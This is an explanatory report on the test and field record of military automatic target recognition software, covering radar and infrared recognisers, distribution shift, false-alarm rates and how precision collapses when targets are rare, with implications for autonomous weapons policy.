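# Automatic target recognition and distribution shift: what the test and combat record says about autonomous weapons

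## What is automatic target recognition, and what is distribution shift?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects in sensor data and labels them as types of military target, with or without a person checking the labels. Engineers have worked on it since at least the early 1960s, when they built optical and electronic devices that could locate one image inside a larger one. Armed forces want it to search more surveillance imagery than analysts can look at, to steer missiles in their last seconds of flight, and to let weapons find targets on their own. A recogniser is any algorithm that does this, whether it compares images with stored examples or with physical models of vehicles, or uses a neural network.

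Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to build or test a recogniser and the data it receives in use. For example, a recogniser built on summer images of tanks in open fields might later be given winter images of the same tanks parked beside barns. This matters for ATR because every accuracy figure comes from a particular collection of images, which may not include the places, seasons and opponents of an actual war.

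### Sensors and clutter

Much of the published evidence on ATR comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images of the ground from a moving platform, in any weather, by day or night. The images can be sharp enough to show the flagpole on a golf course's putting green, as in one reproduced in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993). Other ATR systems use infrared images, which record heat, ordinary optical images, or sonar images, which record sound under water.

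Dudgeon and Lacoss's 1993 introduction, *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition*, explains why recognizing targets is hard with any sensor. In an infrared image, a tank can be hotter or colder than the ground behind it. Its outline changes with the viewing angle, and its turret can point in any direction. The background may be a meadow, a tree line, a desert or a city. Dudgeon and Lacoss also distinguish between noise and clutter. Noise is error from the sensor's electronics and the processing, while clutter is real things in the scene that are not targets. Clutter fills most of any image because targets are sparse.

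### One radar image through a recogniser

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical design of radar recognisers to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where Novak and his colleagues worked. The design has three stages, each slower and more exacting than the one before and applied to less of the image.

The prescreener picks out patches of ground that are brighter on radar than their surroundings. For each small patch, it takes the radar amplitude X, subtracts the average μ of a ring of patches around it, and divides by their standard deviation σ. If (X − μ)/σ exceeds a fixed threshold K, the prescreener keeps the patch. A gap between the patch and the ring keeps a large vehicle from raising μ. This calculation discards most of the ground. The software then cuts out a square 120 feet on a side around whatever remains and passes it on.

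The discriminator removes natural clutter, such as trees. It slides and rotates a vehicle-sized rectangle until it captures as much radar energy as possible, then measures the texture inside: how much brightness varies, how the brightest points are spread out, and what share of the total power comes from the brightest 5% of points. A vehicle returns most of its power from a few very bright reflectors, whereas vegetation returns it more evenly. Buildings and bridges mostly pass this test. *Effects of Polarization and Resolution*, a 1995 follow-up by Novak, Halversen and colleagues, reports that trucks and other vehicles also mostly pass.

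The classifier therefore has to deal with man-made objects. It compares each remaining object with a target library, here 72 templates for each of three vehicles: a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer. Each template averages five images taken one degree apart, so the 72 templates for each vehicle cover a full circle. If the best match scores at least 0.7, the classifier gives the object that vehicle's label. Otherwise, it discards the object as clutter.

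Novak and colleagues ran this system on 5 square kilometres of clutter, 177 uncamouflaged targets and 162 targets under radar camouflage.

| After this stage | What the stage has discarded | False alarms per km² | Uncamouflaged targets kept | Camouflaged targets kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescreener | Ground where nothing stands out | 30 | 100% | 82% |
| Discriminator | Natural clutter | 3 | 100% | 75% |
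| Classifier | Man-made clutter | 0.3 | 100% | 70% |

The perfect scores in the uncamouflaged column deserve little weight, because the engineers had trained the system on those same targets and set its thresholds to keep all of them. The camouflaged column is closer to a real test. Most of the loss there came at the prescreener, the crudest stage, which rejected 18% of the camouflaged targets before any comparison with the library, and later stages could not recover them. The system identified the correct vehicle type for 85% of the camouflaged targets that passed all three stages.

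### Measuring a recogniser

The detection rate is the share of real targets present that the recogniser flags. The false alarm rate is the number of non-targets it flags, usually per square kilometre searched. Correct identification means assigning the right type to a target, for instance labelling a T-72 tank as a T-72. A confuser is a non-target that resembles a target, such as a civilian truck or an allied vehicle, and careful testers include some in their trials. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets, and it is the measure a commander most needs before acting on a flag.

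Most recognisers give each object a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a target. Lowering the threshold detects more targets but also tends to produce more false alarms. Dougherty (2005), in *Automatic Target Recognition*, the report of a panel that advised the US Air Force, illustrates this trade-off by trying to pick out the boys in a group of boys and girls by height alone. With the threshold at 6 feet 3 inches, 5% of the boys pass and none of the girls. At 6 feet 1 inch, 20% of the boys and 1% of the girls pass. The lowest threshold in the example catches 99% of the boys but also 90% of the girls. Plotting these pairs, with detections on the vertical axis and false alarms on the horizontal, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold only moves the user to another point on the same curve. Raising the whole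 curve requires a better recogniser, a better sensor or an easier scene.

Dougherty calls a claim that gives only the detection rate or only the false-alarm rate "meaningless". A recogniser can detect every target by flagging every pixel, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing.

The panel's figures for radar images of 0.3-metre resolution show how sharply false alarms can rise with the detection rate. Recognisers of the time raised about 0.02 false alarms per square kilometre when set to detect 50% of targets, and about one when set to detect 90%. Suppose ten tanks stand somewhere in 100 square kilometres. At the 90% setting, a recogniser would detect nine of them and raise 100 false alarms, a precision of about 8%. At the 50% setting, it would detect five, miss five and raise two false alarms, a precision of about 71%.

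A ROC curve also depends on the population it was measured on. Dougherty notes that if the boys in the example came from the basketball team and the girls from the gymnastics team, the curve would look much better, though the method of telling them apart would be the same. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* states the general rule that a measured detection probability predicts future performance only to the extent that future data resemble the test data. Engineers use "operating conditions" to mean the state of the sensor, the target and the surroundings when an image is taken. They usually call conditions close to those in training "standard" and those that depart from them "extended", terms that come from the US MSTAR programme.

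### Kinds of distribution shift

Training images x and their correct labels y have a joint distribution P(x, y), and distribution shift means that this distribution is different in use. It factors as P(x) times P(y given x) or as P(y) times P(x given y), and the standard names for shifts depend on which factor changes. In covariate shift, the images change but the correct label for any given image does not. In label shift, the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before. In concept shift, the correct label for the same image changes. Sources use these terms differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines label shift as a change in P(y), while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates it with the arrival of a new class. In a military setting, it helps to distinguish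 a change in the mix of classes from the arrival of a new one.

The most familiar kind of shift is a change in appearance. Snow changes how the ground around a vehicle looks, and nightfall does the same for an optical camera. In radar images, appearance depends a good deal on the depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which the sensor looks down. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) includes images of two familiar vehicle types from a much higher angle than the rest of its data, where the vehicles cast shorter radar shadows. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports that a network does worse the further an image's angle is from the closest one it trained on, however many angles the training covered, so training on more angles does not necessarily help. A new sensor can cause the same kind of shift even when the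 scene has not changed. Dougherty describes a programme that updated its sensor between development and production, then found that the recogniser performed worse with the expensive target library the programme had collected.

Changed proportions can lower a recogniser's precision even when every object looks the same as it did in training. At the stricter setting in the tank example, the recogniser detects 50% of tanks and raises 0.02 false alarms per square kilometre. If the 100 square kilometres contain one tank instead of ten, it flags on average 0.5 tanks and two non-targets, and its precision drops from about 71% to 20%. A test range crowded with targets differs in this way from a district with one armoured vehicle among thousands of civilian ones.

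Unknown classes are types of object with no entry in the library. The Lincoln Laboratory system could call such an object clutter, but it labelled 14% of the man-made clutter that reached its classifier as armoured personnel carriers. Dougherty warned that a recogniser that cannot reject non-targets will label civilian, industrial and allied vehicles as targets, and added that most development and testing did not explore the problem.

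The meaning of an image can change even when the image stays the same. An enemy T-72 and a T-72 in a NATO army are the same tank, and a pickup truck may be ordinary traffic in one war and a high-value target in the next. Better image quality does not help a recogniser tell these cases apart, because the information it needs is not in the image.

An enemy can also cause any of these shifts on purpose, with nets, decoys, altered vehicles or new tactics. Error rates are usually estimated by averaging over a sample of conditions, which assumes that conditions arise independently of the recogniser, but an enemy looks for the conditions in which the recogniser fails. Partly for this reason, UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, holds that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in conflict as they did in testing.

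### Why learning from examples carries no guarantee beyond them

A learned recogniser is a function f from images to labels. Training adjusts f to minimise its average error over n labelled examples, (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). If the examples are a large enough random sample, statistics can bound the error on further images from the same distribution, but that bound does not apply to images from a different distribution. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, distinguish risk in the training domain, which training reduces, from risk in the domain of use.

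If every tank in a training set stands on grass and every truck on tarmac, a rule based on the vehicle's shape and a rule based on the ground under it both score 100% on that set, so their scores cannot distinguish them. The second rule relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the target, so it labels a tank on tarmac as a truck.

Recognisers built on templates or physical models have a version of the same weakness. Dougherty writes that their performance depends directly on how complete the target library is, and a complete library is hard to obtain. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists the costs of collecting one: flight hours, hired test ranges, rented foreign vehicles and people to drive them. Hodge and colleagues point out that some situations are too dangerous or too rare to record, which for a weapon would include much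 of combat.

A recogniser need not fail under shift. The Lincoln Laboratory system had trained only on uncamouflaged targets, yet it kept 70% of the camouflaged ones. The engineers had to measure that figure, because nobody could have worked it out from the perfect score in training. A recogniser's confidence scores can replace such a test only if they stay calibrated under the new conditions, meaning that stated confidence still matches actual accuracy.

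### Three uses, three kinds of risk

The same recogniser, with the same ROC curve, can be harmless in one role and dangerous in another, depending on how much ground it searches and whether a person reviews its detections before a weapon fires.

In cueing, the software marks places in an image for a human analyst to look at. Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues (1998) describe such a system, which combined detection and recognition algorithms with image analysts, in *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation*. False alarms take up the analyst's time, and can take up enough of it to make the system useless. Dougherty's panel used a sensor covering 4,000 square kilometres an hour in its worked examples. At one false alarm per square kilometre, such a sensor would produce more than one false alarm a second.

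Terminal guidance steers a weapon in its last seconds towards a target that has already been chosen. The recogniser only has to find that target again in a small area. At the same rate of one false alarm per square kilometre, a search box 300 metres on a side would contain 0.09 false alarms on average. This is why the panel thought false alarms unlikely in this role and advised that the recogniser could run at a high detection rate. It judged that terminal guidance was within the state of the art in 2005, but that ATR was not ready for fully autonomous weapons.

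A weapon that searches an area and chooses what to strike has neither protection. Over 100 square kilometres, the same setting produces about 100 false alarms, and each could lead to a strike on something that is not a target. A wide search also covers more kinds of terrain and vehicles, so the recogniser is more likely to encounter conditions missing from its training.

US policy makes roughly the same distinction. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. An autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these definitions depend mainly on the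 operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* suggests that the phrase about groups could in theory cover a drone whose software identifies a particular formation. An operator would have chosen the group, but the recogniser would still determine which objects on the ground belong to it.

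## What happened to accuracy as tests moved from the laboratory to the field?

In American tests from the early 1990s to about 2010, accuracy fell as testing moved from the laboratory to the field. Recognisers' ability to ignore non-targets declined more than their ability to find and name targets. But the most detailed figures come from laboratory tests that used recorded images and model landscapes. Figures from live trials are scarce because the US military classified many of them.

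### A few degrees of radar angle

In the spring 1993 issue of The Lincoln Laboratory Journal, Lincoln Laboratory engineers Verbout, Irving and Hanes described a template-matching classifier then in use in an operational radar ATR system. Its results were "surprisingly poor" for some types of target. It could misidentify a vehicle that was in its library because the new image and the closest reference image came from different radar geometries. The engineers corrected this by using three-dimensional information about each target to generate better references.

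*ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998) explains why radar images are unusually sensitive to viewing angle. A target's outline changes with angle, as it would in a photograph, but radio waves reflected from neighbouring surfaces also interfere with one another, which covers the image with small bright and dark spots called speckle. Moving the radar by a few degrees hardly changes the outline but rearranges the speckle, so a simple matcher that doesn't allow for this can miss a correct match.

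Vehicles also change shape in ways other than turning a turret. Dudgeon lists hatches and doors that open, and fuel drums, cables, toolboxes and shovels that crews add or remove. Trucks can be empty or loaded, with or without a canvas roof. A library that covered 72 directions around a tank, three depression angles, twelve turret positions and five pieces of equipment that may each be present or absent would need 72 × 3 × 12 × 2⁵, or about 83,000, templates for one type of tank, not counting views in which trees partly hide it.

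### MSTAR and the bet on physical models

In the 1990s, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Air Force's Wright Laboratory took on this problem in the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) programme, which relied on physical models of vehicles. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) argued in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that a recogniser built on measured images can handle only the scenarios in its reference collection. A recogniser with a physical model of each vehicle can instead start from a hypothesis, such as a T-72 facing north-east with its turret turned left. It predicts the radar image such a tank would produce, compares it with the real image and adjusts the hypothesis. If the models are good enough, the recogniser needs no retraining for a new situation.

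MSTAR tested that promise under extended operating conditions, which its designers intended to reflect real battlefields. These included a range of depression angles and squint angles (how far forward or back from directly sideways the radar looks), turned turrets and other moving parts, different equipment, and differences between vehicles of the same type. Some targets were partly hidden behind other objects or affected by layover, in which the echo of something tall falls across whatever stands next to it.

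A model helps only with changes that somebody has thought to model. It can simulate a target with its turret turned, but it doesn't help with a farm vehicle that nobody put in the library. Dudgeon considered confusers, the objects a system may mistake for targets, a problem because engineers may know too little about them to build a model and have too few images of them to build a database.

A fair test of a recogniser meant to cope with conditions missing from its training images requires testers to know exactly which conditions those are. Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997), in *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, responded to the need to evaluate MSTAR's system independently by proposing separate measures, including accuracy, extensibility and robustness. To use them, a tester has to consider how the test images relate to the training images and to the conditions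 the models cover, which a single percentage correct does not show. Ross and Mossing (1999) later counted these concepts, along with a better grasp of what independent evaluation requires, among the programme's contributions.

MSTAR's most lasting product was its image collection, which *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes as a key academic benchmark for the past three decades. The images have a resolution of one foot, measure 128 by 128 pixels and show each vehicle from all sides at one-degree intervals, according to the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020). *LDSF* (2024) describes the usual test under standard conditions, in which researchers train on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees.

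That is a change of two degrees. The vehicle also sits in the middle of every image, so the recogniser never has to search a landscape or decide whether anything is there. A high score shows that the software can distinguish between known vehicles when the view barely changes. Neural networks later scored so well on this test that researchers looked for harder ones. The extended test sets are harder, but researchers have set them up in so many ways that the 2020 survey could compare methods only on the most common subsets.

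### Familiar types, different vehicles

Lincoln Laboratory used MSTAR images to test the recogniser it was building for Semi-Automated IMINT Processing (SAIP), a DARPA project to speed up the reading of radar images. At the time, seven analysts and a supervisor took about half an hour to produce a target report. SAIP's developers wanted two analysts and a supervisor to do it in five minutes.

Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, built templates from ten vehicles and tested the classifier on eight others. Six of the eight were of familiar types: two BMP-2 armoured vehicles, two M2 infantry fighting vehicles and two T-72 tanks. The other two, a Humvee and an M35 truck, were confusers that the classifier was supposed to label unknown. All eighteen vehicles stood in one array at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama in the autumn of 1995, so the classifier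 was tested on new vehicles at the same site.

| Radar resolution | Correct answers, all eight vehicles | Humvee images labelled as a target | M35 truck images labelled as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 93.9% | 23% | 2% |
| 0.5 m | 84.1% | 75% | 5% |
| 1.0 m | 45.4% | 91% | 31% |

The engineers rebuilt the templates at each resolution, so accuracy fell from the top row to the bottom because the images held less detail, not because of distribution shift. Dudgeon's rule of thumb is that a sensor usually needs to put at least 50 to 100 pixels on a target. A tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide fills about 270 resolution cells at 0.3 metres, 100 at 0.5 metres and 25 at 1.0 metre, which fits the sharp drop in accuracy in the last row.

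The Humvee results are more worrying than the overall scores. At 0.5 metres the classifier was right 84.1% of the time overall, but it labelled three out of four Humvee images as targets, most often as M113 armoured personnel carriers. These errors had little effect on the average because most of the test images showed real targets. The same classifier would have scored much lower on a test set with more Humvees.

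The two test T-72s give a cleaner example of shift. One carried fuel drums on its rear, which the library tank did not, and the classifier rejected 15% of its images as unknown even at 0.3 metres. The other lacked the library tank's side skirts, and the classifier rejected fewer than 2% of its images. It would have been hard to predict that drums would matter more than skirts. Worrell, Parker and Bryant likewise found in the 1990s that, for some vehicle types, individual vehicles differed enough to make recognition difficult.

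Novak and colleagues recovered part of the loss at 1.0 metre by using software to sharpen each image before matching, which raised the overall score from 45.4% to 73.4%. A faster version scored 70.0%. The complete system, which ran detection stages first, found more than 80% of the targets with about 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre.

That last figure comes from three false alarms in 30 square kilometres of clutter, and the engineers had seen those images when they chose the detection thresholds. Planners expected the radar on the Global Hawk surveillance drone to cover 140,000 square kilometres a day at the same resolution. Even 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre would then mean 14,000 a day, or about ten a minute.

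### Calculating field accuracy instead of measuring it

Collecting images is slow and expensive, so engineers tried to calculate how well a recogniser would do in a new place. Dudgeon's report reviews these attempts. The mathematics was sound, but it required a probability distribution for the appearance of targets and another for the background, and engineers often assumed bell curves because these were easy to work with. Real data often contain more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, and Dudgeon warned that this can lead engineers to underestimate the false alarm rate.

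Assuming the wrong distribution for background brightness can cause a large error in the predicted false-alarm rate. The detector in SAIP flagged anything more than 3.5 standard deviations brighter than its surroundings. If background brightness followed a bell curve, about one patch of ground in 4,300 would pass that threshold by chance. Under a Laplace distribution with the same mean and standard deviation but heavier tails, about one patch in 280 would pass, producing about fifteen times as many false alarms.

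Running the recogniser on ever larger collections of images avoids the assumption, but Dudgeon doubted that this would reveal much about situations missing from the collection. Engineers could already solve problems with known targets, an even background and a good enough sensor, but neither the recognisers nor the theory could handle a complex background full of man-made objects.

### Infrared recognisers on a model landscape

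The Army had meanwhile been testing infrared recognisers, and on a larger scale. Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997), in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs*, reviewed a programme that had evaluated more than 75 recognisers since the early 1980s. Much of the testing took place at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, on a 400-to-1 scale model landscape. Staff painted the vehicles, rocks and trees by hand so that a television camera with its picture inverted would show something like a thermal image. The model made tests repeatable, so a recogniser from 1992 could be tested on the same scene as one from 1986.

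The recognisers of the early 1980s outlined areas that contrasted with their surroundings and calculated simple measures such as the ratio of height to length. In low clutter they detected at most 70% of targets and identified vehicle types little better than chance. Designers had picked the measures by intuition, and performance dropped significantly when new targets or environmental conditions fell outside the training set. Template matching, which arrived in the late 1980s, raised detection to around 80% in low to medium clutter and improved recognition much more, but false alarm rates remained high. For one modern template matcher, heavier clutter cut the best achievable detection rate by up to 40 percent.

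Detection rates for eight of the recognisers changed sharply at about the same point, where a target's contrast with the background was roughly five times the sensor noise. The algorithms worked in quite different ways, and Ratches and colleagues could find no theoretical reason for the shared threshold. A modest loss of contrast, such as weather can cause, could therefore take a recogniser from a good detection rate to a poor one.

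Walters also gave the same images to recognisers and to people, with fairly little clutter in the scenes.

| Average result | Recognisers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 69% | 68% |
| False alarms per square degree of view | 8.2 | 0.23 |
| Correct type, choosing among three | 71% | 66% |
| Correct type, choosing among eight | 29% | 59% |

The machines roughly matched people in detection rate and in identifying three types of vehicle, but they raised 35 times as many false alarms. Their accuracy also fell far more than people's when there were more types to identify. The systems built for eight types labelled an M60 tank correctly 17% of the time and called it an M163 anti-aircraft vehicle 19% of the time. A battlefield usually contains more than eight kinds of vehicle, so the eight-type score is more relevant than the three-type score, and even it probably overstates how accurate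 the systems would be there.

Ratches and colleagues were fairly confident that results from painted terrain boards carry over to real landscapes, because several experiments had found recogniser performance on terrain-board images and equivalent thermal images to be statistically identical. In *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, Ratches (2011) was more guarded about simulated images in general. They produced detection rates close to those from real scenes but very different false alarm rates, perhaps because artificial backgrounds contain different target-like patches. If so, a laboratory can get the detection rate right and still badly misjudge the false alarm rate, which matters most to the user.

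Nobody knew how to measure clutter, a more basic problem that neither review could solve. Trained observers graded the clutter in each scene as low, medium or high. A commander cannot use such a grade to predict how much worse a recogniser will do in a different place, and clutter that hides a vehicle differs from clutter that hides a person. In 2011 Ratches still listed a reliable measure of clutter among the field's greatest unmet challenges.

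### A trial on an F-16

Tests on laboratory images leave out the aircraft, the pilot and the time pressure. *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task* (Turner, 1995) describes a 1993 demonstration in which the US Air Force built a prototype recogniser into the LANTIRN targeting pod of an F-16 fighter. In the 1991 Gulf War, mobile missile launchers and other vehicles had been hard to find from the air, even in open desert. At the magnification that let a pilot stay at a safe distance, the pod's infrared camera had a field of view only 1.67 degrees wide, which aircrews compared to looking through a soda straw.

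The comparison took 29 flights. On each, the pilot made two attack passes with the recogniser and two without, using target coordinates of varying accuracy so that there was always some ground to search. Without the recogniser, the pilot searched for the vehicles through the infrared camera and simulated as many missile launches as possible. With it, the software picked out objects in order of confidence and the pilot followed its recommendations, as instructed. The trial therefore compared a pilot's choices with the software's, and could not show how many of the software's mistakes a sceptical pilot would have caught.

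The Department of Defense classified the specific results, so Turner reports only an impression that the recogniser did best at long range, where the pilots' own detection declined markedly. The evidence is weak because, as Turner writes, the flights produced only trend information, with too few trials and too little experimental control for a sound comparison. But it favours the recogniser and suggests that human detection also gets worse in the field.

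The aircraft also recorded several hours of infrared video at two test ranges. Eglin Air Force Base in Florida had humid air and a visually busy landscape, but few warm objects besides the targets. Edwards Air Force Base in California had dry air and open ground, but a lot of thermal clutter. Each site was easier in some respects and harder in others, so a single grade of low, medium or high conveys little about either.

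Twelve people later searched the recordings in a laboratory. They detected fewer targets as the range increased, and detections fell faster in the humid air. Wright Laboratory ran three contractors' recognisers on the same recordings. It could not calculate a probability of false alarm, because a recogniser can make a mistake in an almost unlimited number of places in moving video, so evaluators plotted the share of targets detected against the number of false alarms.

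### Tests on images the developers had not seen

The most reliable public figures come from the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's 2005 study, the panel report by Dougherty that supplied the false alarm rates in the tank example above. They stand out because third parties ran several developers' recognisers on images withheld from those developers, so nobody could tune a threshold to fit them.

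The images were also more varied than Lincoln Laboratory's. They had a resolution of 0.3 metres and showed 12 types of target and 15 confuser vehicles, at depression angles of 10, 15 and 25 degrees. Backgrounds varied, and some targets were partly hidden. The images included several individual vehicles and several versions of the same type, with doors, turrets and hatches in different positions. The developers' algorithms gave consistent results, which suggests that the weaknesses were common to the state of the art rather than specific to one company's product.

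| Measure | Set to detect 90% of targets | Set to detect 50% of targets |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms from clutter, per km² | about 1 | 0.02 |
| Correct identification of target type | 85% | 95% |
| Non-targets called targets | 50% | 10% |

Identification held up well. The recogniser named the right vehicle out of twelve 85% of the time, even with changed angles and open hatches, so it had learned something real about vehicles. Accuracy rose to 95% at the stricter setting because only the easier targets were left to name.

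Dougherty's panel called the result in the last row troubling. At the 90% setting, recognisers declared half of the non-targets to be targets and labelled them as some type in the library. Among non-target vehicles about the size of a target, the share rose to 90%, the same rate at which the recognisers flagged tanks. A flag could therefore help distinguish a large vehicle from a bush, but it was almost no help in telling whether the vehicle was an enemy's. The panel drew the same conclusion for areas with civilian or friendly traffic, and warned against using the algorithms autonomously there.

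In the Lincoln Laboratory test at the same resolution, the classifier gave a target label to only 12% of confuser images. The rise from 12% to 50% doesn't measure distribution shift alone, because the algorithms, thresholds and vehicles all differed. Two confusers are also a very small sample of the vehicles on roads. The 1997 classifier would have looked almost perfect with only the M35 truck as a confuser, and poor with only the Humvee.

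The panel suggested training recognisers on non-target vehicles, which it called the surest way to reduce such errors. That should work for the vehicles included in training, but it may not work for unfamiliar ones. The panel noted that recognisers could have trouble under apparently harmless conditions that their training data did not represent. For the near term, it advised limiting the list of targets, accepting a lower detection rate and keeping a person involved.

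Surveillance was also difficult for recognisers. Global Hawk's radar images had a resolution of one metre, and recognisers do worse at that resolution than at 0.3 metres. The panel found false alarm rates as much as 100 times too high for a recogniser to screen the images a single aircraft could collect at full speed. Analysts could not keep up without such help, so commanders limited the images they requested and used only a small fraction of the aircraft's capacity. They also used radar only when optical and infrared sensors could not do the job.

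The panel's judgement on autonomous weapons followed from these measurements. False alarms were too frequent, identification was not reliable enough, and a weapon has less room and power for computing than a ground station. The panel wrote that these limits together conflicted with the rules of engagement and military law. It approved terminal guidance because the search area is much smaller, as the previous section explained. Both judgements applied to the technology of the time, and the panel expected research to ease the constraints over time.

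In the panel's view, the few successful systems that reached service, such as the scene-matching navigation in the Tomahawk cruise missile and the radar of the Apache Longbow helicopter, had narrow tasks and limited goals, and engineers had reworked them repeatedly. The Longbow's recogniser took more than ten years to develop. Even a finished system could get worse, as happened when one programme's new production sensor made its expensive target library less useful. The panel thought developers tended naturally to be overenthusiastic about their own systems, and recommended that an independent body certify recognisers before the Air Force bought them.

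### Where recognisers still earned their place

Six years later Ratches, who had spent almost 40 years at the Army's night vision laboratory, described the performance available to the US military as "largely deficient compared to the requirements", though he could not give precise figures in an unclassified article. Recognisers that assist a person worked usefully in low clutter, but in medium and high clutter they raised so many false alarms that a vehicle crew might switch them off. False alarms could also endanger the crew, because firing at a false target gives away the crew's position.

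The training data was part of the problem. Military infrared images were usually classified, so universities with foreign students could not use them, and researchers instead developed algorithms on images of civilian vehicles on American highways. Ratches thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to extrapolate from these images to a realistic battle. Government evaluators and companies also regularly argued over whether a set of test images represented the conditions of use.

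Recognisers did somewhat better from the air than from the ground. Vehicles seen from above look less like the clutter around them, and the aircraft's known altitude makes it easier to work out how large a target should appear. A camera on the ground faces the horizon, so its picture includes objects at many different distances. A person working with a recogniser could find targets in about a tenth of the time that a person needed alone, which is why the military kept paying for the research. Ratches expected this assisted use to mature first, and thought that full automation might be unattainable or at best take a long time.

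The Army also had some success with the easier task of detecting changes on ground it watched continuously. Software could compare each new image with an earlier one of the same place and report what had appeared or disappeared. This method needs no library of enemy vehicles, and the earlier image supplies the right background. But it works only where an earlier image exists, and a person still has to identify any new object.

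## How many of the objects a recogniser flags are real targets?

A recogniser that detects 90% of the targets in an area can still be wrong about more than 90% of the objects it flags, because in most places other objects far outnumber the targets.

### Counting true and false detections

Suppose 100 square kilometres contain 10 targets and 50 civilian vehicles, and a recogniser performs as well there as the ones in the Air Force's 2005 study did on images their developers had not seen. Dougherty gives separate error rates for a sensitive setting, which detects 90% of targets, and a cautious setting, which detects 50%.

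| In 100 km² | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
| False alarms from clutter | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 0.02 = 2 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 50 × 0.5 = 25 | 50 × 0.1 = 5 |
| Precision | 9 of 134, or 7% | 5 of 12, or 42% |

Switching from the sensitive to the cautious setting cuts false alarms from clutter by a factor of 50, but those from civilian vehicles by a factor of only 5. At the sensitive setting, clutter causes most of the false alarms, so adding civilian traffic hardly changes precision. At the cautious setting, civilian vehicles cause five of the seven false alarms and lower precision from 71% to 42%.

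The calculation assumes that clutter and vehicles produce separate errors, that the recogniser judges each object once, and that civilian vehicles resemble the non-targets in the study. If all 50 civilian vehicles were the size of a target, the sensitive setting would flag 90% of them and precision would be about 6%. The calculation also assumes that the measured rates hold in a new place, which is its most generous assumption because the field record gives good reason to expect worse.

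The rates are also two decades old, and a better recogniser would have lower ones. To reach 90% precision while still detecting nine targets, it could make only one false detection in the 100 square kilometres. It would meet that limit if, for example, it produced 0.005 false alarms per square kilometre from clutter and flagged 1% of civilian vehicles. That is 200 times fewer false alarms from clutter and 50 times fewer civilian vehicles flagged than at the sensitive setting in 2005.

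### The same recogniser in a different area

Let T be the number of targets per square kilometre and C the number of civilian vehicles. Let P be the detection rate, F the false alarms from clutter per square kilometre, and Q the share of civilian vehicles that the recogniser flags. Then

precision = PT / (PT + F + QC).

*Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Dunkel, 2002) uses a version of this formula with a single class of false target to estimate how likely a declared target is to be real. P, F and Q describe the recogniser under given conditions, and T and C describe the area. The next table changes only T and C.

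| Targets and civilian vehicles in 100 km² | Precision, sensitive setting | Precision, cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 targets, 50 civilian vehicles | 26% | 78% |
| 10 targets, 50 civilian vehicles | 7% | 42% |
| 10 targets, 500 civilian vehicles | 2.5% | 9% |
| 1 target, 50 civilian vehicles | 0.7% | 7% |
| 1 target, 500 civilian vehicles | 0.3% | 1% |

A commander who watched the software run at the cautious setting against an armoured force would have seen that about four in five of the objects it flagged were real targets. In a populated district with one target left, 99 in 100 of the objects flagged by the same software at the same threshold would be false alarms.

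*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured the effect in financial data, where an official record showed which detections were real. The detector looked for economic announcements by flagging sudden moves in the price of stock-index futures. It was run on three sets of dates. Precision was 100% where every date had an announcement, 91% where 82% did, and 18% where about 10% did. Averaging the first two results would have given a prediction of about 95% for the third. The formula, given the share of real announcements in each set, came within 3.3% of the measured precision every time.

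Huang and colleagues also explain why a test in which nearly every object is a target gives little warning of false alarms. Even a recogniser that flags everything will have high precision on such a test. The test contains too few non-targets to measure how often the recogniser mistakes them for targets, which is the rate that matters most once targets become rare.

Recent studies outside the military show that neural networks can still produce many false alarms. *Open-vocabulary* detectors search an image for whatever object a user names in words. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) reports that one such detector, OWLv2, produced 2.2 false alarms for every true detection, a precision of about 31%. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) counted "person" detections in images with nobody in them. At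 one common threshold, a detector called GLIP made about 21 per image, though adapting it to the task removed a large share of them. The same study found that detectors with similar overall accuracy could have very different false alarm rates. Neither result can substitute for a military false alarm rate, because the targets, sensors and thresholds differ.

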